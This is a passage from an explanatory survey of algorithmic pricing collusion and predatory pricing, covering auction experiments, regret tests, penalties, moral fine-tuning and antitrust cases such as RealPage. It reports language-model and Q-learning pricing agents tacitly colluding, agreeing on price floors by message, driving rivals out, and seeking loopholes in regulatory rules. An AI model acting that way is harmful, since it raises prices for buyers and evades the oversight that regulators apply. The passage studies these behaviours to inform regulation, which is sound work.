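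Under the other rule, the seller in the slot keeps it in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. A price cut therefore pays off for many rounds, and rivals can't cancel the gain by matching it. Suppose the margin is 0.30 and nobody can charge less than the cost of 1. A seller that charges 1.30 earns 0.283 a round and can keep the slot forever, because a rival would have to charge less than 1 to take it. A two-seller cartel with one slot earns 0.552 a round, or 0.276 each, so either member earns more by leaving and charging 1.30. Below 1.30, whoever is cheapest at the start keeps the slot for good. In theory, competition for the slot then drives the price down to cost, however patient the sellers are.

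The agents showed part of this effect. In the best case with quite different products, prices fell by 18%, to about 1.38, and buyers' surplus rose by 25%. With similar products, surplus rose by up to 75%. Agents that also kept track of who held the slot charged still less, and buyers' surplus rose by as much as 50% even with quite different products. But the benefit shrank sharply when every buyer saw only one seller. A hidden seller then earned nothing at most of the prices it tried, so it couldn't learn that a lower price might be profitable. Letting a few buyers see every seller avoids this problem. In the version published in 2023, Johnson and colleagues attribute the success of such rules to the agents' difficulty in taking turns and splitting the profit.

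The rule's drawback is that it protects whoever holds the slot. A newcomer that can make the product for 0.80 would have to sell at a loss, below 0.70, to displace a seller charging 1. Johnson and colleagues suggest, in a supplement to the 2023 paper, that the platform could occasionally suspend the advantage at random. In theory, prices still fall to cost if the advantage is large enough and suspensions are rare enough.

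Platforms also may not want lower prices, because many take a share of each sale. In the experiments, the platform's revenue per visitor fell. To break even, it needed about 0.3% more visitors for each 1% gain in buyers' surplus when products were similar, but 2% more when they were not. A platform also doesn't know its sellers' costs. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) addresses this by having the platform learn a single display rule that has to work across different hidden costs.

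### What bidders learn after an auction

Websites sell most of their display advertising in automated auctions that take milliseconds. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the runner-up's bid in a second-price auction. Because the bidders are buyers, they collude by keeping their bids low, and their savings come out of the website's revenue.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning agents bid a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. The permitted bids rose in steps of 0.05, and the competitive bid was the highest one below 1 in both first-price and second-price auctions. The agents learned to bid competitively in second-price auctions, but their bids averaged only 0.24 in first-price auctions. The agents kept no record of earlier auctions, so they could not have been punishing each other.

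The difference comes from how the agents respond when their bids differ. Suppose A bids 0.80 and B bids 0.20 for an item worth 1. In a first-price auction, A earns 0.20 but could earn 0.75 by bidding 0.25, so it lowers its bid towards B's and the two may meet at a low bid. In a second-price auction, A pays 0.20 and has no reason to bid less. B can win only by bidding more than A, so the two meet at a high bid.

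When Google moved its advertising exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their agents the same information and had them use it to update their estimates of what every possible bid would earn, not only the bid they had made. Bids then rose to the competitive level.

Suppose both agents used to bid 0.30 and now bid 0.40. Each still wins half the time, so its average profit has dropped from 0.35 to 0.30. If an agent updates its estimate only for the bid it makes, its estimate for 0.30 is still the higher one, so it tries 0.30 again, and eventually the other agent does too. An agent that is told the lowest bid that would have won can calculate that 0.30 would now lose every time. It lowers its estimate for 0.30, and the two agents don't return to that bid. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's pricing agents charged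 competitive prices when they, too, updated their estimates for options they hadn't chosen.

More information about rivals had the opposite effect in the Gemini pricing markets, where prices fell when the agents couldn't see each other's prices. How an agent uses the information seems to matter more than how much it has. A bidder without memory can use the information only to judge its own alternatives, whereas a language model can also use it to follow its rival or avoid a price war.

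Advertisers' agents could ignore the extra information and keep their bids low, but each can earn more by outbidding its rival. If the rival bids about 0.25, an agent that discovers it can win every auction at 0.30 raises its average profit from 0.375 to 0.70.

The low bids depend on which algorithms the bidders use and how they are set up. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced them, but found that they disappeared under other Q-learning settings and when a Q-learning agent faced a different common algorithm, such as Exp3. Some exchanges lost revenue after switching to first-price auctions, but Bichler and colleagues suggest a reason other than collusion. They suggest that it happened because firms that bid for advertisers often try to maximise the return on each dollar rather than total profit.

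Suppose a bid of 0.50 for an item worth 1 wins 80% of the time, and a bid of 0.25 wins half the time. The higher bid has a higher expected profit, 0.40 against 0.375. But the expected return, measured as expected profit divided by the bid, is 80% for the higher bid and 150% for the lower one. An agent that maximises this return bids 0.25 whatever it knows about its rivals' bids, so better feedback would not restore the revenue.

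### Slower prices and batched trades

When one seller can reprice faster than its rivals, prices can rise without collusion, as in Brown and MacKay's theory from the previous section. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's price.

| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
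|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same moment | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| The fast seller responds at once | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

When the slow seller raises its price by 1, the fast seller's best price rises by 0.25, so the slow seller loses fewer customers by charging a high price than before. Both sellers earn more, and buyers pay higher prices. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article, concludes that a single firm with a superior algorithm can cause this kind of harm, and that antitrust law can't solve it.

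If a rule made all sellers change their prices at the same fixed times, the example would return to 4.00. The rule would do less against tacit collusion. With daily price changes, a seller that undercuts would keep its new customers for a day instead of a few seconds before anyone could respond. But at 5% yearly interest, the discount factor from one day to the next is still about 0.9999, far above the threshold for sustaining collusion with any realistic number of sellers. Slow repricing would seriously hinder Q-learning, since even the shortest training in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would take more than a thousand years at one price a day, but language models don't need that training.

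Speed matters even more in finance. Suppose a trader is offering a share for 100.00 when news makes it worth 100.10. On most exchanges, the fastest rival buys it before the trader can withdraw the offer, and gains the 0.10 that the trader loses. In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them all at one price. The trader would usually have time to withdraw the offer. If not, fast rivals would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards 100.10. Being a millisecond faster would help only when the news arrived in the last millisecond of the interval, or about 1% of the time.

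Batching orders is unlikely to stop traders from colluding. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, speculators earned supracompetitive profits even though the market maker filled all of a period's orders at one price, as in a batch auction.

### Testing an algorithm for regret

A regulator could also set a standard for the pricing algorithm itself. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline and two graduate students propose requiring sellers to show low regret. A seller's regret is the extra profit it could have earned by following a simple alternative strategy, given what its rivals charged. According to Quanta Magazine, the method doesn't require access to the algorithm's code.

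A lot depends on which alternatives the seller's profit is compared with. The weakest version compares it with what the seller would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Suppose two sellers with no costs always charge the same price and split one sale per round. Over eight rounds they charge 1 four times, 2 twice, 4 once and 8 once. The prices add up to 20, so each seller earns 10.

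| Fixed price instead | Sales won | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 8 | 1 | about 8 |
| Just under 4 | 2 | about 8 |
| Just under 2 | 4 | about 8 |
| Just under 1 | 8 | about 8 |

No fixed price would have earned more than 10, so neither seller has any regret. Yet buyers pay 2.50 on average for a product that costs nothing to make.

Hartline's proposal uses a stricter version, known as calibrated regret or swap regret. For each price a seller charged, it measures how much more the seller would have earned by replacing that price with another one every time. In the example, a seller that charged 7.99 instead of 8 would have won that sale outright and earned almost 8 instead of 4, so its regret is high. If both sellers keep this kind of regret low, prices end up competitive. The follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), shows that some collusion can pass the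 weaker version even when the sellers have no outside signal to coordinate on.

### High prices without threats

The proof in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, mentioned in the first section, shows what can go wrong when only one seller has low regret. In its model, buyers will pay up to 1, neither seller has any costs, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. Seller A uses a low-regret algorithm, while seller B ignores A and draws its price at random from a fixed distribution in every round.

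Because B's distribution never changes, one price (or a few equally good ones) would have earned A the most over the whole game. If A kept charging any other price, its regret would grow, so A must end up charging its best price against B in nearly every round.

Even completely random pricing by B can keep A's price up. If B's price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, A makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* when it charges *p*, and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. A therefore earns the most by charging 0.50. B then undercuts A in half the rounds, at an average price of 0.25. A earns 0.25 a round, B earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375 on average, though competition would have brought the price close to zero.

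B can do better with a different distribution. It charges almost 1 in 37% of rounds and spreads its other prices between 0.37 and 1, so that the chance of its price exceeding any *x* in that range is 0.37/*x*. A then earns about *x* × 0.37/*x*, or 0.37, at every price in the range, and a tiny adjustment by B makes the highest price A's best choice. So A charges nearly 1 and sells in the 37% of rounds when B charges even more. B undercuts A in the other rounds and also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, about three quarters of the monopoly price.

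A cannot gain by switching strategies because it already has the best reply to B's fixed distribution. If A's algorithm has low swap regret, an earlier theorem implies that any gain B could make by switching, even to a strategy that uses threats, becomes negligible in a long game.

The figure of 0.74 matches numerical calculations with up to 200 price steps. The proof covers any low-regret algorithm but guarantees only that B's profit is at least about 1% of the monopoly level. This shows that prices need not fall towards cost as the price steps become finer, but not that they will be close to the monopoly price.

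The stricter condition solves the problem only if it applies to both sellers. B would fail a test for swap regret because it sells nothing in the 37% of rounds when it charges almost 1, and a price just below A's would have won every sale in those rounds. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* makes this point in reply to the proof. Aaron Roth, one of the five researchers behind the proof, doubts that the law can hold sellers to this condition. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he told Quanta, adding that this has not historically been illegal. A shop that sets a high price and forgets about it would also fail the test.

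Sellers can also cheat the test by pretending to have higher costs, a limitation noted in the follow-up paper. In the logit duopoly, where each unit actually costs 1, a price of 1.80 is far above the competitive level, but it would be exactly competitive if each unit cost 1.38. Two sellers that priced as if their unit cost were 1.38 would pass unless the regulator could rule that cost out, so the regulator still needs to know something about costs.

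A regret test might also detect predatory pricing, although nobody designed it for that. In the first section's example, A loses 10 a round by charging 0.90 while B charges 1.50. A price just under 1.50 would have earned A almost 50, so the test would measure the sacrifice as regret. But it would also flag a seller that cuts its price to attract customers who will stay, as the low-cost firm in Pieroth and colleagues' market does even when no rival can leave.

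### Warnings, penalties and moral training

Language-model agents take instructions, so the easiest rule to apply is to tell them not to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with two stronger measures in the duopoly of Fish and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The warning told the agents that someone was monitoring the market. The second measure was a program that deducted a penalty from each agent's profit, and the third was an extra seller that charged random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

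The index in this table measures price, not profit, from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price.

| Rule | Profit prompt: price | Index | Undercutting prompt: price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random extra seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs. With the undercutting prompt, prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it. This increase may be due to chance, as each combination had only seven runs, all with the same model.

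Garra's penalty, which follows a model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, grew with the overcharge and with how long it lasted. A fixed fine is the same whether a cartel charges 1.60 or 1.90, so a cartel that has accepted the risk of being fined may as well charge 1.90. In each round, the program multiplied a seller's accumulated overcharge by a chance of detection, which also rose with the price. If the accumulated overcharge was 40 and the chance was 10%, the agent's profit fell by 4.

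The agents never learned that the penalty existed, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had guessed. They saw only that high prices earned them less. A hidden penalty therefore has an advantage over a warning, which an agent may ignore or misread. But the program had to know the competitive price to calculate the overcharge. A real regulator would have to estimate that price, and firms would have a reason to exaggerate their costs, as they would under a regret test.

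The extra seller had the largest effect. Adding a seller lowers the competitive price by itself, from 1.47 to about 1.38, but that explains less than a quarter of the fall in price under the profit prompt. The intervention would be hard to use in a real market, because someone would have to run a business that prices at random. Garra also kept the extra seller in the market throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether prices would rise again after it left.

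A developer can also retrain the model. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on solutions to simple economic games. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the other also gave weight to Immanuel Kant's principle of acting as one would want everyone to act. Both models then set prices in a duopoly, under one prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion and another that emphasised competition.

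With the first prompt, all the models charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly level, and the moral version charged the least. With the competitive prompt, the self-interested version charged the competitive price, the moral version charged well below it, and the original charged slightly above it. Changing the prompt affected the moral version least, which would be useful to a regulator who can't check every firm's instructions.

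The reason the moral training lowered prices is unclear. A seller that considers what would happen if both sellers did the same, and counts only the sellers' interests, should choose the monopoly price. The training may have led the model to consider buyers' interests too, or it may have made the model generally reluctant to exploit people. The model's behaviour in an unfamiliar market is hard to predict without knowing which explanation is right.

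Firms would also have little reason to choose a model that charges less than the competitive price, because it gives up profit in every round. If a large firm did use one, its smaller rivals could lose money until they closed, even though the model was not trying to drive them out.

### Two rules against predatory pricing

None of these measures deals with rivals leaving the market. The American economists Aaron Edlin and William Baumol made the two best-known proposals that do. In 2002, Edlin proposed barring a dominant firm from responding with deep price cuts for a year or more after a much cheaper newcomer enters. Baumol's 1979 proposal would allow the cuts but make the firm keep its low price if the newcomer left.

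Edlin's rule targets the sacrifice stage of predatory pricing, when the incumbent cuts its price to drive out a rival. In the first section's example, 100 buyers each value the good at 2. When A is alone, it charges 2 and earns 100 a round. B then enters at 1.60, 20% below A's price. Without a rule, A can drop its price to 0.90 until B closes. If B expects that, it never enters, and A keeps charging 2 without having to cut its price. Under Edlin's rule, A can't make the cut, so B has time to earn back its entry costs.

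A's best defence is then to charge less before anyone arrives. If only newcomers that are at least 20% cheaper get protection, A is safe at a price of 1.25, because a newcomer would have to sell at cost to qualify. A would earn just 25 a round, so it would do this only if entry were likely enough.

Learning agents might adapt in ways that hurt buyers. B's agent would probably discover that 1.60 is the highest price that gives it protection, and charge that price for as long as the protection lasted. Buyers would then miss the lower prices that a price war or ordinary competition would bring. A's agent might make many small price cuts instead of one deep one, so the rule would have to limit the total reduction. Inefficient newcomers could also survive until the protection ended.

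Baumol's rule deters predatory pricing by preventing recoupment. If A drives B out at 0.90, it must keep selling at 0.90 and losing 10 a round, so it has no reason to start. A price of 1.10 isn't worthwhile either, because A would permanently earn 10 a round instead of the 25 it earned when both charged 1.50. A would gain only by cutting its price to a level above 1.25 that B could not match. B would leave only if its costs were above that price, and buyers would keep the lower price.

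In the earlier example from Pieroth and colleagues' market, the low-cost firm earned 0.417 a round by raising its price from 0.54 to 1.16 once both rivals had left. If it had to keep its price at 0.54, it would earn only 0.038 a round, and its profit over the four rounds would fall from 0.872 to about 0.11. It would earn 0.438 in the market where nobody can leave, so on these numbers predation would no longer pay.

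An agent trained under Baumol's rule would have a strong incentive to find gaps in it. If the rule counted only the price on the day a rival closed, the agent might raise its price shortly before then, once the rival was certain to fail. It might also leave the rival a few customers so that the rival never officially exited. A real firm could recoup its losses on other products or claim that its costs had risen. Johnson and colleagues' rule for the display slot resembles Baumol's, since a seller that raises its price can lose the slot. But it would not prevent recoupment, because once the rivals had gone, nobody would be left to take the slot.

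Edlin and three colleagues tested both rules on human players in a laboratory. Edlin's rule led to lower prices before entry and more entry, and Baumol's led to lower prices after exit. Under both rules, competition after entry was weaker than without a rule, but buyers were better off overall.

Baumol's rule would be simple to test with learning agents, because researchers would only have to cap the survivors' prices in Pieroth and colleagues' market. Edlin's rule would take more work. All three firms in that market start together, so researchers would first have to add a dominant firm and a newcomer that can decide whether to enter.

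## Competition law for pricing agents

Most competition law is older than pricing software. Courts look for an agreement between firms in collusion cases, and mainly at whether the price was below cost in predation cases. Learning agents can keep prices high without an agreement and drive out a rival without selling below cost, so their owners may profit from either without breaking the law.

### What counts as an agreement

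Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers concerted practices, and British law uses nearly the same wording. In a 1972 case about dyes, the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation" for the risks of competition. A European firm can therefore break the law without promising anything, for example by telling a rival what it will charge next month.

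Both systems let a firm watch its rivals' prices and respond. *Brooke Group*, the cigarette case from the first section, describes tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Parallel prices are also weak evidence of an agreement. The European court's 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment accepted them as proof only if coordination was the sole plausible explanation.

### Agents that exchange messages

Some agents in the vending-machine games agreed on price floors by email. Real firms whose agents did this would be in serious legal trouble. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if it fails, so GPT-5.6 Sol's owner could not defend itself by pointing out that Sol immediately undercut the $2.15 floor.

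Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The law covers contracts rather than cartels, but it would make it awkward for a firm to accept the sales its agent arranges while arguing that it never agreed to the price floor.

An agent's objections to collusion may give its owner little legal protection. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann tested language models in a duopoly with a competitive price of 6 and a cartel price of 8. The agents settled above the competitive price without being told to, and when they could communicate, their messages included concerns about collusion. In Europe, a firm that receives an illegal proposal can protect itself by openly rejecting it, but a court would probably also expect the firm to price independently afterwards.

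### Agents that only watch prices

The same high price is generally lawful if the agents reach it without exchanging messages. In two of Tran and Yu's markets, GPT-5.2 sustained tacit collusion by matching any price cut in the next round, a rule that a firm may legally adopt on its own.

The American law professor Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this gap in 1962, arguing that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals would react, because no rational seller can do that. But buyers lose the same amount whether or not the sellers spoke, and Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that sellers who hold prices up together have made a choice that the law could punish.

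Software weakens Turner's objection. A court can order a firm to remove a rival's price from its agent's inputs, even though it can't order a manager to forget that price. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, such as those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Investigators could examine the program's code, or feed it invented prices and record how it responds, but they can't inspect a manager's thinking in these ways.

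In the experiments, many agents kept prices high without an effective threat of punishment, so a ban on punishment would miss them. A ban on high prices would cover them, but a court would need to know the competitive price and would in effect become a price regulator. A ban on punishment could also discourage ordinary competition, in which firms match their rivals' price cuts, because a firm that feared prosecution for doing so might leave its price where it was.

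A firm may also be unable to tell in advance whether its agent will break a ban on high prices. The Q-learning agents in the audit mostly stopped charging high prices when they changed partners, so the same program would be legal or illegal depending on which program a rival had bought. Harrington's approach is more workable because it concerns what a firm's own agent does. It would suit GPT-5.2, which had an explicit matching rule, better than the Q-learners, which had no clear rule to prohibit.

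### Rivals that rent the same software

When competitors use the same vendor's software, each has an agreement with the vendor, and the legal question is whether they also have an agreement with each other.

*Eturas* (2016) concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that used a common booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the software. The European Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting or reporting it. An agency that never read the message was not liable merely because the administrator had sent it.

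In 2025, a US federal appeals court held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that several Las Vegas Strip hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not unlawfully restrain competition between them. The hotel guests who sued did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels could reject its recommendations.

### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The department alleged that the landlords had agreed to share this information and that, by adopting the software, they had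 also agreed to align how they set rents. It also alleged that they knew what the software was for, quoting the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships".

The second theory covers more conduct than the first, because software can align prices without sharing confidential information. For example, the complaint alleged that RealPage's software never recommended a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

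RealPage and the department settled in November 2025. The terms they filed separate the moment when the software recommends a rent from the earlier training of its models:

- When recommending a rent, the software may use the landlord's own data and public data. It may use other landlords' confidential data only in narrow cases, such as a new building that borrows a rental history from another metropolitan area.
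- Training data from other landlords must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. RealPage generally may not train on rents, though one model may use old renewal offers.
- Existing models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas, and new ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting it.
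- Any room above the price ceiling requires equal room below the floor.

Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling $2,200. A landlord who lets the software go 5% above the ceiling, to $2,310, must now also let it go 5% below the floor, to $1,710. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months, and the government may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years but can end after four if the government decides it is no longer needed.

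A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems too harsh about the data rules, which remove the most direct way for one landlord's plans to affect another's rent. The rules also make it harder for a shared model to drift towards high prices in the way Cao and Hu thought it might, because that requires retraining on competitors' results. But landlords may still rent the same model and feed it public rents, which are all the data that agents that only watch prices need.

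Renters had brought their own lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 15 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The defendants deny the allegations and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Both main cases settled, so neither produced a final ruling on whether landlords who use the same software have agreed with one another.

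Some state cases continue. North Carolina's was still active after the federal approval, WSOC-TV reported. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the attorneys general of four other states and Washington, D.C. may seek fines and injunctions, but the renters' settlements bar them from claiming money on residents' behalf.

### New laws in California and New York

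California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to every industry. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, it defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that "uses competitor data to recommend, align ...". Taken literally, this could include a general-purpose language model if two rival shops both rent it and each gives it the other's prices.

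Renting the model would not be illegal by itself. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2025), prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and separately prohibits coercing someone into adopting a recommended price. The coercion rule requires no conspiracy, so it could apply to a vendor that threatened to cut off landlords who kept overriding its recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard creates uncertainty on coercive uses* (2025) explains that legislators dropped an early draft's ban on algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data.

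AB 325's larger effect may be on how a case begins. A plaintiff under California's antitrust law now needs to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with a stricter federal standard. The gap may be narrower, because the Supreme Court's leading decision, *Twombly* (2007), also requires plausibility, though it held that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Still, a plaintiff whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss gains access to the defendant's records. For a language-model agent, those could include its prompt and its notes, which Tran and Yu needed to identify GPT-5.2's matching rule.

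New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only housing but goes further. One provision barred landlords from setting rents using recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". Under that wording, a tenant would not have to show that the landlords had talked to one another.

RealPage sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them (Devlin 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). A law restricting such speech must fit its purpose reasonably well, and she found that this one probably did not, though she called the decision a "close call". New York has asked the court to reconsider. RealPage opposes the request (Law360, *RealPage Says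 NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

The ruling concerns software that advises landlords. An agent that sets the rent itself doesn't advise anyone, so its owner might have a weaker claim to free speech. If courts accept that distinction, states could more easily regulate fully automatic pricing than software that leaves the decision to a person.

### European enforcement

In early European cases, people made an agreement and then used software to carry it out. In 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller that had agreed with a rival not to undercut it on Amazon. Both sellers had set their repricing software to follow the agreement. In 2018, the European Commission fined four electronics manufacturers a total of €111 million for stopping retailers from discounting their products. The manufacturers used monitoring software to find discounters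 quickly. Many other retailers used programs that matched competitors' prices, so one retailer's increase could spread across the market.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm as under its owner's control, much like an employee. Under the guidelines, Article 101 still requires an agreement or a concerted practice, so it doesn't cover two agents that reach high prices independently.

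### When a low price is illegal

*Brooke Group* requires a predatory pricing plaintiff to show that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller was likely to recoup its losses. The Supreme Court left the measure open, and many lower courts use average variable cost, which is the cost per unit of inputs that vary with output, such as materials. Average total cost also includes a share of fixed costs such as rent.

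The European Court of Justice set out its test for predatory pricing in *AKZO* (1991), a case about a chemicals company that had threatened and undercut a smaller rival. The test applies only to firms that already dominate their market.

| Price | United States (*Brooke Group*) | European Union (*AKZO*) |
|---|---|---|
| Below average variable cost | Illegal if recoupment is likely | Presumed illegal |
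| Between average variable and average total cost | Often lawful, but courts differ | Illegal if part of a plan to eliminate a competitor |
| Above average total cost | Lawful | Normally lawful |

Later European judgments confirmed that a plaintiff need not prove recoupment. The reasoning in *AKZO* is that a firm loses money on each sale below average variable cost, so it has little reason to make that sale except to remove a competitor.

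In the example based on *Algorithmic Predation*, firm A has a unit cost of 0.51 and drives out both rivals by charging 0.55 and then 0.54. The market has no fixed costs, so A's prices are above both cost measures, and A would normally win a predatory pricing case in either system.

Adding a fixed cost would change the result under European law. A sells 0.45 units in the first round, so rent of 0.03 a round would raise its average total cost to about 0.58. A price of 0.55 would then be illegal if A were dominant and had a plan to eliminate its rivals. American courts that use average variable cost would still find the price lawful.

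Dominance would be hard to show, because all three firms start with the same demand. A makes 60% of sales in the first round, but only because of the price cut in dispute. A plan to ruin competitors would also be hard to show, since a neural network leaves no written record of one. Investigators could instead work out what A would charge if no firm could leave the market. Here that is 0.51 and then 0.64, so only A's second price, 0.54, looks like an attempt to remove rivals.

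European law sometimes condemns prices that are above cost. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the court condemned a group of shipping lines with over 90% of the traffic on a route between Europe and Central Africa. They had scheduled ships close to a newcomer's sailing dates and matched or undercut its rates. The court relied on the group's near-monopoly and its stated aim of removing the newcomer, so the judgment is of little use against an ordinary firm whose agent never states an aim.

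### Targeted discounts and believable threats

Two law review articles from 2023, Christopher Leslie's *Predatory Pricing Algorithms* and Thomas Cheng and Julian Nowag's *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion*, argue that courts underestimate predatory pricing by software. Judges doubt that predation is profitable because the predator has to sell at a loss to many customers. A predator whose algorithm can identify the customers most likely to leave can limit its losses by offering the low price only to them.

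Suppose A serves 100 buyers at 1.50, with a unit cost of 1, and a newcomer appeals to 20 of them. If A lets those 20 go, it earns 40 a round from the rest. If it charges everyone 0.90, it loses 10. If it offers 0.90 only to the 20, it loses 2 on them and still earns 40 from the rest, for a profit of 38. Compared with letting the 20 go, the price war costs A 50 a round if it cuts the price for everyone, but only 2 if it targets the cut. Once the newcomer leaves, A can charge all 100 buyers 1.50 again and earn 50 a round. That is 10 more than it would earn without the 20, enough to cover five rounds of targeted predation.

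A's average price during the price war is 1.38, well above its cost, so a court that averaged over all of A's sales would find no pricing below cost. Cheng and Nowag argue for looking at the targeted sales. Checking for a separate recoupment stage is also less informative when A can finance its discounts from other customers at the same time. European law can already cover some of these cases. In 2019, the Commission fined Qualcomm €242 million for selling chips below cost to two important customers, Huawei and ZTE, to drive out a smaller supplier. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2024.

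Leslie also argues that software can make a threat believable. Rivals know that a manager who threatens a long price war may lose the nerve to continue, whereas a program can undercut them automatically. A rival that believes the program will continue for as long as necessary may leave at once or never enter, so a court may have hardly any low-priced sales to compare with cost.

A pricing program's commitment to a price war is weaker than it sounds, because the owner can switch the program off when losses grow, and a rival usually can't inspect the code. The threat would be more convincing from a firm that had let its software finish several price wars. Amazon's software automatically matched Quidsi's diaper prices, but people had decided to bear the losses.

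Courts have good reason to be cautious about stricter rules, which could discourage legitimate price cuts. *Brooke Group* describes controlling harmful above-cost prices without that risk as "beyond the practical ability of a judicial tribunal". In the example, A could have kept the 20 buyers at a profit by offering them 1.10. Shops often compete this way, and a rule that treated every discount for a rival's customers as suspicious would protect rivals at buyers' expense. Applying the cost test to the targeted sales would leave the 1.10 offer lawful and catch the one at 0.90. This seems a better first step than banning above-cost predation, though it would not stop the low-cost firm in *Algorithmic Predation*.

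### Who answers for the agent

An agent cannot pay a fine, so the law has to hold a person or company responsible. If an agent's messages form a cartel, the firm that uses it is the obvious defendant. A European judgment about an outside consultant, *VM Remonts* (2016), held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, knew of and intended to contribute to the plan, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A court that treated agents the same way could hold a firm liable for ignoring published evidence that its model forms cartels.

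Intent causes more trouble in other cases. American prosecutors must prove it to convict anyone of price-fixing, and a claim of attempted monopolisation requires a specific intent to monopolise. In either case, intent would be hard to prove if a firm asked its agent only for profit and the agent discovered predatory pricing. It would be easier to prove if managers learned what the agent was doing and left it running. EU fines require only intention or negligence, and a finding of abuse of dominance doesn't always depend on intent.

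Another California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves in a civil case by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove that the conduct was illegal, and independent high pricing usually isn't.

### Certifying agents before they trade

A regulator could act before harm occurs by certifying agents, so that only those that pass a test may make decisions in a market. Jain and Kiran propose a milder version in which firms disclose their agents' prompts and, before deployment, run simulations with differently worded ones. They also want American agencies to explain when similar prompts create legal risk and to protect firms whose decisions are truly independent.

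EU financial regulation is a partial precedent. It already requires trading firms to test their algorithms before using them on an exchange, though mainly to prevent malfunctions and disorderly markets.

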